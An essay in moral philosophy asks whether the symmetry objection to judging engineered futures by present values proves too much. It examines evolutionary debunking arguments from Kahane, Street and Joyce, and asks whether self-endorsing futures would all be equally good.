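# Whether the symmetry objection to present values proves too much

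## The symmetry objection and the charge against it

The symmetry objection is an argument in moral philosophy against judging the future by present values. Suppose that one generation uses its power to determine what later people will want and admire. Present people may intensely dislike the resulting world, while the people who live in it like it very well. Defenders of the objection say that present people may not judge that world by their own values, because nobody now alive chose the evolution, culture and upbringing that produced those values, just as nobody in the engineered future will have chosen the design that produced theirs. Critics answer that this reasoning proves too much. They say that anyone who applies it consistently ends up unable to justify any value judgment, or has to count every future as equally good so long as its inhabitants endorse it.

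An early version comes from the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to design a world for the people who would live in it. He dismissed "I wouldn't like it" as the complaint of someone who mistakes his own conditioning for established values. Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, quotes the passage and asks whether the attitudes of his own time deserve a privileged position in decisions about later generations. He is troubled by "utopian adjustment", in which a planner redesigns people and their world to fit each other. Two familiar complaints about utopias are that future people would not share the planner's outlook and that they would resent having no say in what they become. The planner can answer both by giving people his outlook and making them indifferent to having a say. Glover thinks the answer to the second complaint fails, because autonomy may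 matter apart from the contentment it brings. But he also thinks the problem goes beyond autonomy, since some engineered lives would be free and happy yet seem futile by present values. Skinner would call that judgment of futility a prejudice.

### Three futures

Three imagined futures can serve as fixed cases. In future A, people value knowledge, friendship and open argument, and they acquired these values through upbringing, roughly as present people acquired theirs. In future B, an earlier generation engineered the inhabitants to be content with the same tasks and the same meals every day, and to wish for nothing else. In future C, an earlier generation engineered the inhabitants to value contests in which they suffer badly. They feel the pain as much as anyone would, but they think the contests are worth it.

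All three populations are meant to approve wholeheartedly of their lives and of the values by which they judge them, so A, B and C are all self-endorsing futures. Glover calls a way of life "internally adequate" when the person living it prefers it to every alternative he knows of and also finds it worthwhile in itself. He adds the second condition to exclude a grim life that someone prefers only because the alternatives are grimmer. The people of C meet both conditions. Glover grants that if two worlds were otherwise alike, the satisfaction of one population would count heavily in favour of its world. But all three populations here are satisfied, so any ranking of A, B and C must rest on something else.

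Future B closely resembles some cases in Glover's book. One is a Sisyphus who wants nothing more than to roll his stone. Another is the "Human Zoo", where thousands of people contentedly choose to build towers out of marzipan, hop about in complicated patterns or knit huge maps of the moon. Nobody would stop the stone-roller from doing something else if he no longer wanted to roll stones. So a critic of B has to object to how narrow its people's desires are, rather than simply say that they lack freedom.

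Nor can the critic say that the people in B and C were brainwashed, since none of them ever held other values that an engineer then overwrote. In an essay on C. S. Lewis's "conditioners" (planners who fix the values of all later generations), the philosopher Carlsmith imagines a choice between creating Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, and creating Bob, who would love joy and be glad to exist. Choosing Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain until she resembles him, because Alice already has values and the alteration goes against them. The engineers of B and C created people with certain values, as Bob's creator does, so whatever is wrong with those futures is not the wrong done to Alice.

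### The premises

In numbered form the objection runs as follows.

1. Present values have causes that their holders did not choose.
2. Engineered values have causes that their holders did not choose.
3. A difference in origin alone gives neither set of values authority over the other.
4. So present people may not use present values to rank a future whose people share those values against one whose people hold engineered ones.

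If the argument works, present people are not entitled to rank A above B, or even above C, on the basis of their own values.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The objection depends mostly on the third, and the best support for it comes from a related debate about whether it is permissible to design people at all. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, argues that ends given by evolution and ends given by a designer are derivative in the same sense. Breeders made Labrador retrievers that enjoy fetching, but the dog itself wants to fetch, and fetching is part of what makes its life go well. Humans did not give themselves their hunger either. Petersen then imagines that natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, produces humans born with a strong love of art or science, and that a machine makes a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them today. Anyone who calls the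 original free and the duplicate unfree makes freedom depend on how a person came to exist, even though the two are otherwise identical.

Petersen uses the device to discuss freedom, but it also applies to values. Suppose evolution had produced a population exactly like B's without an engineer. It would be odd for present people to claim authority over the engineered population but not the evolved one. Carlsmith reaches a similar view by a different argument. Unsteered nature shaped present values, but it also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, and he sees no reason in principle to prefer it to deliberate choice as a source of the future's values.

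Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019) presents Petersen's reasoning as a "no difference" argument, which holds that raising a natural child and programming an artificial person do not differ in any important way, so nobody can object to the second merely because it involves programming. The philosopher Maciej Musial, following Jürgen Habermas, disagrees. He holds that a child can at least talk back to its parents' expectations, while a designed person finds them already built in. The designed person can also trace a trait to somebody's intention, whereas a short man can attribute his height only to genetic chance. Musial also thinks the relation between designer and designed is unequal from the start. The post replies that a desire with untidy causes is no more truly one's own than a desire with a single identifiable cause, and that untidy causes only make it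 easier to believe that one is self-made. It concedes, however, that a person designed to love doing someone's ironing might have grounds for complaint on learning of it.

That concession may well extend to B, but it weakens the third premise less than it seems to. Musial describes a wrong that designers do to the people they design. It does not follow that those people are mistaken about what is worth having, such as friendship, or that present values are a better guide to it.

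### Three claims about origin

Talk of symmetry tends to conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that both sets of values have causes, which is true but does not by itself undermine either set. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, observes that every belief has a causal explanation and that merely having one does not affect a belief's justification. Had Einstein been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt the theory of relativity.

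A stronger claim, the third premise, is that neither set of values gains authority from its origin. The strongest claim is that neither set has any authority at all, and the numbered premises do not establish it. Suppose two witnesses to a road accident come from different towns. Neither earns a jury's trust by coming from a particular town, but that does not mean neither is worth hearing, since one of them may have had a clear view of the road.

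The same example exposes a gap in the objection. The third premise implies only that present people may not prefer their own values *because of* where those values came from. To reach the fourth line, the defender needs a further premise, usually unstated, that only a difference in origin could give one set of values authority over the other. This premise makes the argument valid but also very general, because nothing in it is specific to engineering. Someone who condemns slavery today can always imagine people whose upbringing led them to approve of it, and both the approval and the condemnation have unchosen causes.

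### What it is to prove too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning, applied consistently, yields conclusions that its proponent and everyone else reject. Suppose a father forbids his daughter to cycle to school because she might get hurt. She replies that she might also get hurt walking there, sitting in his car, or using the stairs at home, none of which he forbids. If the mere possibility of injury were reason enough to forbid cycling, it would be reason enough to forbid these too. In *Proving Too Much*, Alexander (2013) distinguishes two things that go by this name, the fault of having such an argument and the technique of pointing out the fault, which the daughter uses here.

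She has not shown that cycling is safe. The road to her school may be terrible, and then her father is right for a reason he did not give. The technique also doesn't identify his mistake by itself. If valid reasoning leads to a false conclusion, at least one premise is false, but the conclusion doesn't show which. The false premise is easy to spot in the father's case, where he assumed that any risk of injury is a reason to forbid, but in philosophy it often isn't. Kahane says of a sweeping sceptical argument about values that even someone who could show its conclusion must be false would still have to find out which premise to give up.

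Critics can reject either the third premise or the tacit one and say that the symmetry objection proves too much, but their choice affects how present people can justify preferring A to B. If critics reject the third premise, they accept that evolved or inherited values have a privileged pedigree, and present people may then rank A above B on pedigree alone. If they reject the tacit premise instead, pedigree still gives no reason to prefer A, and present people need some other reason.

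Defenders of symmetry can also charge their opponents with proving too much. Petersen reads Steve Torrance as holding that a being cannot be a person if its purposes come from another's design. He objects that this proves too much, because if God designed humans, then humans would not be people. Their biological parents count as outside makers as well. This dispute concerns moral standing, not the authority of values, but it shows how easily a theory that makes origin decisive can count against the people who hold it.

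Anyone facing the charge can also accept the consequence, as the father could by forbidding the stairs. If a critic says that the symmetry objection puts C on a level with A, a defender may reply that this sounds absurd only to people with present values, so the critic has relied on the very values in dispute. The strength of this reply depends on which consequence the critic has in mind.

### The two alleged excesses

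The first is evaluative skepticism, the view that no belief about what is good, bad or worth doing is justified. The tacit premise leads to it because the premise is general. If present values have no authority over engineered ones, they have none over any other rival with unchosen causes, and someone can describe such a rival for every value judgment. On this reading, a present person has no justified opinion about whether C is worse than A or whether torture is bad.

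The second is indifference, the judgment that all self-endorsing futures are equally good. On this view, once present values drop out, the only test left is whether the inhabitants approve, and A, B and C all pass. Glover writes that a planner who answers every complaint by designing people who do not share it has found a way of "silencing any objection to anything", and could make slavery acceptable by designing people who like being slaves. Petersen goes about as far as anyone in treating design and evolution alike, and he defends creating people who love doing laundry, but he does not conclude that every approved life is equally good. He says that on just about any ethical view it would be wrong to design someone for a predictably miserable life, or to crave tasks that are dangerous for them, and the second description comes close to C.

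The two excesses, scepticism and indifference, are easy to confuse because both leave a person unable to say that A is better than C, but they are incompatible. A sceptic has no justified view on how the three futures compare, whereas someone who is indifferent judges them equally good, which is an evaluative judgment that needs justification like any other.

### Debunking, objectivism and constructivism

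A *debunking argument* concludes that a belief is unjustified because of how it was caused. Kahane builds such arguments from two premises, one about what caused the belief and one about how that cause relates to the truth. An *off-track process* produces beliefs without responding to whether they are true. The clearest example is flipping a coin to decide what to believe, but most off-track processes are not random. Kahane mentions the doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he did the opposite.

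When the mother learns this about herself, she acquires an *undermining defeater*, which is information that removes the support for her belief without showing that the belief is false. Her admiration is no longer evidence that her son is admirable, but the discovery gives her no reason to think he isn't. Similarly, debunking the belief that C is worse than A would not show that C is just as good as A.

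All this assumes that there are facts that could make the beliefs true. *Objectivism* is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes to them. If it is correct, the whole population of C could be wrong about the contests, and so could everyone now alive. The worry about origins is then that we may have no reason to expect evolution, or an engineer, to have given anyone knowledge of such facts. Kahane argues that debunking arguments about values have force only against people who hold some such view, because if ultimate concerns are themselves the source of value, there is no independent truth that they could fail to match.

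*Constructivism* is a view of that second sort. It holds that what is valuable for an agent depends on what follows from the agent's own evaluative standpoint. People can still approve of things that are not good for them, since they can fail to see what follows from their own values. A man in C might prize the contests because he prizes courage, and might find on reflection that courage does not require them. But if his values, down to the most basic, really do support the contests, a constructivist cannot appeal to any further fact about value to show that he is wrong.

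## The view that the objection ends in evaluative skepticism

The symmetry objection tacitly assumes that only a difference in origin could give one set of values authority over another, which looks arbitrary when stated baldly. If a present person who thinks life in B too narrow were asked why, she would normally mention what B's people are missing, not evolution or her parents. But if the questioner keeps asking why friendship or variety is worth having, she will soon be able to say only that it seems so to her. Kahane thinks the origin of a belief matters most at this point. We can examine an argument and ignore the life story of whoever gave it, but when a belief rests only on an intuition, and that intuition came from something unconnected with the truth, the belief has no other support.

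So critics who say that the symmetry objection ends in evaluative skepticism can object that its tacit premise is very general. They can go further and argue that anyone who takes origins seriously is already committed to a debunking argument that, once started, undermines every evaluative belief.

### One schema, three applications

Kahane reduces debunking arguments to a schema, in which S is any person and p is whatever that person believes:

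- *Causal premise:* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise:* X is an off-track process.
- *Conclusion:* S's belief that p is unjustified.

The schema's causal premise holds only if an off-track process explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for anything that tracks the truth. Kahane mentions a speculation that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease first drew Marx to the subject, he may then have found good reasons for his view and kept believing it because of them.

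For present values, let p be the belief that the contests in C are not worth the suffering, and let X be the evolutionary history that gave present people their horror of injury. Selection preserved this horror because those who felt it left more descendants, and it would have done so whatever was objectively good or bad. Kahane adds that the details of this history hardly matter. If a disposition spread by genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is), its origin is even more like a coin flip than if selection had favoured it.

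Let p be the belief, universal in C, that the contests are worth it, and let X be the engineers' decision to make people believe this. Whether X is off track depends on why the engineers made that decision. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid put the most trust in beliefs that people form naturally, before anyone teaches them. Kahane grants that this is reasonable for someone who thinks that an all-knowing and perfectly good God implanted those beliefs. A human engineer with the same qualities would also be a reliable source. But C's engineers may have simply liked watching contests, and then they would have made the same decision even if the contests were worthless. If they sincerely tried to install the best values, they could only judge by their own values, which came from evolution and upbringing like everyone else's.

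The last application of the objection does not depend on genes or engineers. Everyone's values result from some history. If no such history is responsive to what is objectively valuable, then nobody's evaluative beliefs are justified, whether parents, priests, planners or evolution shaped them.

### Where the debunking stops

People who use debunking arguments in ethics usually want to discredit one opinion and keep another. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that common views about abortion and euthanasia may be a legacy of two thousand years of Christianity. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have seen Singer's own utilitarianism as part of the same legacy. Kahane then asks where the debunking stops, applying it to one kind of belief after another.

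Most people feel obliged to help a child in front of them but much less so to help children far away. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, asks readers to suppose that this is only because their ancestors never dealt with anyone far away. If so, he would be uncomfortable saying that he ignores distant children because of an accident of evolution and is perfectly justified in doing so. Greene takes this to favour a wider altruism. Kahane replies that an accident of evolution also explains concern for the nearby child, so the evolutionary explanation supports caring about neither child just as much. An egoist could be equally uncomfortable saying that he sacrifices his own welfare because evolution happened to make him sensitive to other people's troubles, and that he is perfectly justified in doing so.

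Egoism is also vulnerable to evolutionary debunking. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter observe that animals that care more about themselves tend to leave more offspring. Evolution would therefore have made people more likely to think that they have a special reason to care about their own pain and death, whether or not they have one. That leaves the belief that pain is bad, which Kahane counts among the most obvious candidates for debunking. This belief is also hard to defend on other grounds, because people seem to hold it simply from reflecting on what pain is like, and no deeper principle appears to support it.

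At each of these stages, present people lose another ground for ranking the three futures. If their altruism is unjustified, they have no reason to mind what happens to strangers in C. If the belief that pain is bad is unjustified, they can't even say why the contests are bad for the contestants.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops the worry into an argument against objectivism, which she calls realism about value. She begins with how a creature's values affect its reproductive success. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason for doing something would soon die. Many strange values are possible, such as treating the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it, but people nearly everywhere value survival, put their own children before strangers and think they should return favours. Chimpanzees show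 simpler versions of some of these tendencies. Street thinks that selection shaped wordless tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these tendencies strongly influenced the judgments people make once they can reflect. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits fully formed moral opinions.

Objectivists then have to say how selection is related to the evaluative truth. If they say there is no relation, Street argues, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might get there, but only by extraordinary luck.

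The obvious reply is that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. They have spent centuries thinking about what is worth having and have given up many values that came naturally to them. Street accepts that reflection has had a large influence, but she denies that, on this view, it gets people any closer to objective truth. To test one value judgment, a person has to rely on others, and those came from the same source. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. The comparison seems apt for very general values, but it depends on nearly all value judgments being contaminated, since a person with a few sound ones could start from those.

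Objectivists might say instead that there is a relation, because selection favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis competing with others. Her own hypothesis, the adaptive link account, is that ancestors who thought they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants. This explains the belief without assuming that it is true. It also avoids having to explain how grasping an objective value could have helped anyone survive, which the tracking account leaves unexplained. Noticing a predator helps because predators eat people, but many objectivists think that evaluative facts don't cause anything. The adaptive link account also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which a defender of tracking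 can hardly say evolved because it is correct.

Some objectivists answer that insight into value arose as a by-product of another ability, as the capacity for astrophysics did. Street replies that the same dilemma applies to that underlying ability. If it had nothing to do with value, it would be astonishing for it to yield so specialised a skill, as if the human eye had appeared as a side effect of some unrelated trait. If the underlying ability was itself a basic ability to grasp values, objectivists still need to explain how selection produced it.

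Physical pain is the hardest case for Street, because its badness seems not to depend on anyone's attitudes. She considers two definitions of pain. On the first, a sensation can count as pain even if the person feels no urge to be rid of it. A patient who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation of a broken leg is then still in pain, and an objectivist has to say that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. Street finds this implausible, although the patient may have other reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk. On the second definition, a sensation is pain only if the person unreflectively takes it as something to avoid or stop. Its badness then depends at least partly on an evaluative attitude, which the objectivist denies.

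The people of C dislike the sensation of injury as much as anyone, so they are in pain by either definition. They disagree with present people about whether the contest makes up for that pain. Even if an objectivist wins the argument about pain, this does little to settle the disagreement, because someone can be certain that pain is bad without knowing how much pain a victory is worth.

Street says at the end that her dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian. It works for any cause of people's values that meets two conditions. The cause must have shaped their values so extensively that calling it a distortion leads to skepticism, and there must be a better explanation than the claim that it tracked the truth. The engineering of B and C meets the first condition by stipulation, and it meets the second whenever the engineers' own motives are enough to explain what they did.

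### Joyce's argument and the hive-bees

Richard Joyce published a similar argument about morality in the same year, in *The Evolution of Morality*. Kahane pairs it with Darwin's remark about how conscience might have differed if humans had evolved to be more like hive-bees. Unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. These imaginary people are much like the people of C, except that no engineer made them. They would feel duty as strongly as present people do, and an evolutionary biologist could explain their feelings in the same way.

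Joyce objects that the evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs does not have to assume that any of them are true. Researchers who study how the moral sense evolved suppose only that thinking of actions as right or wrong was useful in the ancestral environment, not that the actions really were right or wrong. Joyce concludes that people have no grounds for their moral beliefs one way or the other.

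Joyce illustrates this with an example that *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* quotes. Someone has always believed that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. She then discovers beyond doubt that somebody once slipped her a pill that makes people believe this, and that a different pill would have made her believe he won. Joyce thinks she should lose faith in her belief. The pill gave her a true belief, but she cannot know that it is true until she has other evidence.

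According to Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Street and Joyce both conclude that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. They respond to this conclusion in opposite ways. Street thinks it implausible that nearly all our evaluative beliefs are unjustified, so she rejects objectivism and holds that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of those who value things. Joyce keeps objectivism as an account of morality and accepts that moral beliefs are unjustified.

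Kahane traces the disagreement to how Joyce and Street understand objectivism. Joyce treats it as a claim about what moral words mean. People who call something wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone wants, and this remains true however poorly supported their beliefs turn out to be. For Street, objectivism is a substantive claim about value that has to fit with our other beliefs about value, so she can count a wildly implausible result against it. In effect, she charges objectivism with proving too much and identifies it as the premise to give up.

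Street and Joyce also differ about the argument's scope. Street argues against objectivism about all evaluative claims, including claims about a person's reason to avoid a headache. Joyce thinks that only moral claims are supposed to bind people whatever they want, so the argument doesn't affect ordinary reasons that depend on a person's desires. He appeals to these ordinary reasons to recommend that people keep talking and thinking in moral terms as a useful fiction, without believing moral claims.

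### The variant that leaves no reasons

Kahane considers what follows if Joyce is right that objectivism is a claim about meaning, which an unwelcome result cannot refute, and Street's opponents are right that it applies to every evaluative claim, including claims about what anyone has reason to do. Street could then no longer reject objectivism on the ground that skepticism is implausible. Joyce also could not defend keeping morality as a useful fiction, because the belief that this would be useful is itself evaluative and has no more justification than the beliefs the fiction was meant to replace.

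On this variant, nobody justifiably believes that there is a reason to do anything. A woman with a headache has no justified belief that she should take an aspirin. A generation deciding whether to build C has no justified belief that it ought to refrain, and none that it may go ahead. This is the strongest form of the skepticism that critics say the symmetry objection leads to.

### Having a cause and being off track

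The argument depends on how often a process would produce a belief when the belief is false. Suppose that there are 200 claims about value, of which 100 are true and 100 are false, and that people have no other way of telling which are which. Evolution and upbringing lead them to believe 95 of the true ones and 95 of the false ones. They then hold 190 beliefs, and exactly half are true. In terms of probability, with even prior odds and a 0.95 chance of holding a belief whether it is true or not, the probability that a belief they hold is true is

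0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5.

Holding the belief gives them no evidence that it is true. Now suppose they would believe 95 of the true claims but only 80 of the false ones. Of their 175 beliefs, 95 are true, so the probability that a given belief is true rises to 95/175, or about 0.54. Evolution and upbringing still influence them enormously, and they still believe most of the false claims, but holding a belief is now weak evidence that it is true.

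Skepticism follows only in the first case. The symmetry objection has shown only that both present and engineered values have causes that their holders didn't choose, which is equally true in the second case. It is also true of eyesight, but eyesight can still be reliable. If a person would believe that there is a fire in front of her with probability 0.95 when there is one and 0.05 when there isn't, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, then her belief is 95 per cent likely to be true.

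A skeptic can fairly reply that a probability of 0.54 is a weak basis for deciding how to live. Agreement among independent sources could raise it. If ten people each had those chances of believing a claim, formed their opinions independently, and all believed it, its probability would rise to about 0.85. But present people share most of their evolutionary history, so their opinions are far from independent. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit making a related point, that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, then the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. Agreement in C is even weaker evidence. If the same engineers made a million people love the contests, their agreement is roughly as much evidence as one person's opinion.

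How skeptical the conclusion is also depends on the judgments' prior probability. Street argues that objectivists who see no relation between selection and evaluative truth must conclude that most of our evaluative judgments are probably false, which is a stronger claim than that they are unjustified. She thinks this follows because people could have made such varied judgments that only a fluke would have made most of the actual ones true. She finds the conclusion far-fetched and counts it against their view. If a claim has nine equally likely rivals, its prior probability is 0.1, and an off-track process leaves it at 0.1, so the claim is probably false. If the prior probability is 0.5, the same process leaves the claim as likely to be true as false.

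Many objectivists think that basic truths about value could not have been otherwise. If torture is bad, for example, it could not have been fine. On this view, the second probability has to describe how strongly someone who is unsure about the claim should expect people to believe it, supposing it is false, rather than how often people would believe it in situations where it is false. Street and Joyce can accept this reading, since they argue that the best explanation of our values would lead us to expect the same beliefs whether the claim is true or false.

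### How good the causal premise is

Street and Joyce therefore offer support for the 0.95 and 0.95 case, which the symmetry objection by itself does not. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses they both use, on empirical and theoretical grounds. Kahane's point about genetic drift limits the force of this criticism, because a debunker doesn't need any particular evolutionary story to be correct. But he does need some story in which nothing responsive to value helped form the beliefs, and doubts about selection don't provide one.

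Kahane has reservations about the causal premise. Street describes our values as thoroughly saturated with evolutionary influence, and Kahane asks whether this means all of them or just many. If it means many, then skepticism about everything doesn't follow. Values differ so much between and within cultures that he thinks evolution is very unlikely to explain all of them in any straightforward way. Perhaps nobody can tell which values it has distorted, but that would call for suspending judgment until somebody can. Kahane also distinguishes the claim that none of our evaluative beliefs is justified from the claim that we are unable to justify any. If the second claim is false, the skepticism might be short-lived. Nonetheless, he thinks the global argument has considerable force, and that even if it fails, evolution has probably influenced more of our values than most debunkers suppose.

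*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* makes a different criticism, about what natural selection explains. Suppose that every child in a classroom can read at third-grade level because the school admits only children who can. The admission rule explains why the room contains only such readers, but not how Katie, one of those children, learned to read. Her teacher may have taught her very well. Likewise, selection explains why the world contains people who value their children's lives and few who don't. The paper argues that this doesn't explain how any particular person came to value them, and so doesn't show that she came to do so in a bad way. The case of the woman who took Joyce's pill is different, because the pill explains her own belief.

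This criticism threatens the symmetry, since engineering looks more like the pill. If engineers edited the genes of each person in C so that he would love the contests, their decision explains why *he* loves them. A defender of present values might conclude that engineered values have a debunking history while evolved ones don't. But suppose the engineers had edited nothing and had only picked, from millions of embryos, the ones that would grow up to love the contests. Their decision would then resemble the school's admission rule. It is hard to believe that the people of C would have better grounds for loving the contests if their engineers had used the second method. The skeptic can also ask about the genes and upbringing of one living person instead of about selection. The paper allows that objectivists may have trouble explaining how anyone comes to know moral facts, and denies only that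 evolution adds to that trouble.

In a later book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, Joyce argues that moral intuitions are too untrustworthy to justify moral beliefs. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, replies that Joyce's reasons are inadequate. Both assume that untrustworthiness must be argued for, whereas in the symmetry objection, the loss of authority follows directly from unchosen causes.

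### An unwelcome conclusion

Kahane warns against declaring the argument refuted because it implies that nobody has a reason to take an aspirin. Some people reject evolution because they think it implies that nothing matters, which would be awful. He replies that being disturbed by a conclusion is no reason to reject the premises, and that if nothing matters, then it doesn't matter that nothing matters.

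The charge that the objection proves too much works only if evaluative skepticism is false, or at least less credible than the objection's premises taken together. A critic who says only that skepticism would be intolerable has given no evidence against it. She might do better to say that she knows it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun, and is more certain of this than of any theory about how her ancestors' values evolved. Kahane considers this reply and notes that her certainty could itself have a debunking explanation. A defender of the symmetry objection would say the same, and would add that people in C feel just as certain about the contests.

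He does allow a more modest use for her reluctance. Anyone should want strong grounds before accepting evaluative skepticism, because it would overturn an enormous number of beliefs and because someone who accepted it by mistake might stop responding to things that are valuable. This justifies careful scrutiny of the premises, though it can't show that one of them is false. If the critic scrutinizes the symmetry objection this way, she can grant that nobody chose the causes of her values and still ask why she should think she would have held them just as readily if they were mistaken.

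## The view that it makes all self-endorsing futures equally good

Some critics expect the symmetry objection to lead to a definite verdict about the future rather than to doubt. If A, B and C are equally good, a generation able to bring about any of them could choose by lot and would have nothing to regret if it drew C, with its painful contests.

### From a ban on outside judges to a tie

The reasoning behind this verdict has five steps.

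1. Present people may not use present values to rank a future whose people share those values against one whose people hold engineered ones.
2. For the same reason, nobody may rank a future by values from outside it.
3. So whoever judges a future must use its own inhabitants' values.
4. By that standard, every self-endorsing future does equally well.
5. So all self-endorsing futures are equally good.

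The first step is the conclusion of the symmetry objection, and the second applies it even-handedly. If present people may not judge C, the people of C may not judge A either. But the third step doesn't follow. If the organisers of a poetry competition dismiss a judge because he grew up in the same village as one of the poets, they haven't decided that each poet should mark her own poem. They could look for another judge or give no prize.

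The third step rests on an unstated premise that how good a future is depends only on whether its inhabitants approve of it. This is a controversial value judgment. It comes naturally to people raised to value tolerance and consent, but others might find it odd. A later population might revere its founders and believe that only they can say how well it is living. If present people are those founders, judging this future by its inhabitants' values means asking present people, whom the first step ruled out as judges.

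The fourth step has a separate problem. By definition, the people of a self-endorsing future approve of it, but two populations can approve of their futures to different degrees, just as two students can pass an exam with different marks. Someone could stipulate that the people of A and C are equally enthusiastic, but she would then need a scale for comparing their enthusiasm, and neither population's values provide one.

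Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a similar difficulty within a single life. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he will never regret whichever he chooses. Suppose we judge his evening by the preferences he ends up with. If he stays in, staying in was better, and if he goes out, the party was better, so each option turns out to be better than the other. The same happens with the three futures. If B comes about, its people rank B first, and if C comes about, its people rank C first. Judging the futures by the values of whoever ends up existing therefore gives conflicting rankings rather than a tie.

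Parfit's remedy is to count the preferences he would have in either case and take account of their strength. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in with *King Lear*, staying in gives him the better evening. Applied to whole futures, this remedy produces a tie only when the populations are equally glad. Engineers could then easily break the tie by making the people of C a little gladder.

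### Whose scores count

To see what the tie depends on, suppose that people with each set of values score all three futures out of ten.

| | By A's values | By B's values | By C's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Future B | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Future C | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Present people's marks would look much like those in the first column. If each future gets only its own inhabitants' mark, A, B and C all score 10. If all the marks count, A scores 21, while B and C score 15 each. If B's values count three times, perhaps because B would have three times as many people, B scores 35, A scores 33 and C scores 17.

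Someone who distrusts present values might strike out the first column, since A's values are close to present ones. That doesn't produce a tie either, because B then has 12 and A and C each have 11. She might instead distrust adding marks from different populations, and compare the futures in pairs by asking which ranks higher under most of the value sets. A then beats both B and C by two to one, and C beats B by two to one. All these results come from the same nine numbers, and choosing between the results means deciding whose approval matters and how much.

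A defender of the tie has a reason for using only the three tens, because the other six marks are outsiders' opinions, which the second step of the argument excludes. But the claim that A, B and C are equally good is also a comparison made from outside all three futures. No population in the table accepts it, since each rates its own future well above the other two.

### Giving every ranking equal weight

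One can also argue for the tie without appealing to the inhabitants. If no set of values has authority over any other, perhaps every possible ranking of the futures should count equally. Each ranking is then cancelled by its reverse. For example, the futures A, B and C can be ranked in six ways. A comes above B in three of them and below B in the other three, and the same holds for every other pair. If a future gets two points for coming first and one for coming second, each future gets six points in total.

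The arithmetic is correct, but it works for any futures, whether or not they are self-endorsing. If we add a future D, whose people are in constant agony and wish they had never existed, there are 24 possible orders, and D comes above A in twelve of them. The cancellation argument therefore makes D exactly as good as A, although it was meant to show only that *self-endorsing* futures are equally good. A defender of the argument could exclude every ranking that puts D above another future, and the six that remain would still leave A, B and C tied. But she would then be giving some value judgments no weight, and a critic can ask why rankings that put C above A should be treated differently.

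It is also unclear why a ranking that nobody holds should count. The full range of possible values is wide enough to include those of Street's creature that screams at purple things. Among values that people hold, disagreements rarely cancel exactly. In the table, A is six marks above C by A's values, but C is only five marks above A by C's values.

A defender may argue instead that nobody knows which ranking is correct, so everyone should treat them all as equally likely. But ignorance doesn't determine how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who gives equal weight to "A is best" and "A is not best" gives A a probability of one half, whereas someone who gives equal weight to A, B and C gives it one third. Even if equal probabilities were the right response, they would show only that the futures are equally good bets, not that they are equally good, just as two sealed envelopes may be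 equally good bets when one holds £100 and the other holds nothing.

### Equal, incomparable or unknown

People who cannot rank two things often call them equal, and philosophers use the small-improvement test to check whether they really mean it. Suppose a woman thinks neither a career in law nor a career in music is better than the other, and the law firm then adds £50 a year to its offer. If she had thought the careers exactly equal, she should now prefer law, because the job is slightly better. But she will very likely still be undecided, which suggests that she thinks the careers *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

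We can apply the test to the contests. Let C-plus be just like C, except that everyone in it has one fewer cold each year. The people of C would prefer C-plus, and so would almost anyone else. If C is exactly as good as A, then C-plus is better than A, and a generation with the choice ought to create a world of agonising contests rather than one like its own, only because people in C-plus have slightly fewer colds than people in C. Anyone who accepts indifference has to accept this as well, and I suspect few people would.

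 Someone who refuses probably believes that A and C are incomparable.

A refusal to put C-plus above A counts against a belief in exact equality, but it doesn't show that the person finds the futures incomparable. She might think that one is better but not know which. Similarly, someone holding two unopened parcels may be unable to say which is heavier, even after a gram is added to one of them, although their weights are comparable.

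Incomparability creates its own problem for a planner. Let A-plus be A with one fewer cold. If A-plus and C are incomparable, he can swap A-plus for C without choosing anything worse. If C and A are also incomparable, he can then swap C for A in the same way. He ends up with A when he could have kept A-plus, which almost everyone prefers to A.

The colds are also a problem for anyone who judges a world only by whether its inhabitants approve of it. The people of A and of A-plus all approve of their worlds, so both worlds pass, and present people would have no reason to spare anyone a cold even if they could do so without any sacrifice. The people of A would disagree. Respecting their view requires counting degrees of approval, and then slightly stronger approval in any population would be enough to break the tie.

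An evaluative skeptic has no justified answer to whether C-plus is better than A. She cannot even say that C-plus is better than C, because on her view the belief that colds are bad is as unjustified as any other. She and an indifferent person might both draw lots between A and C, but they would respond differently if offered C-plus.

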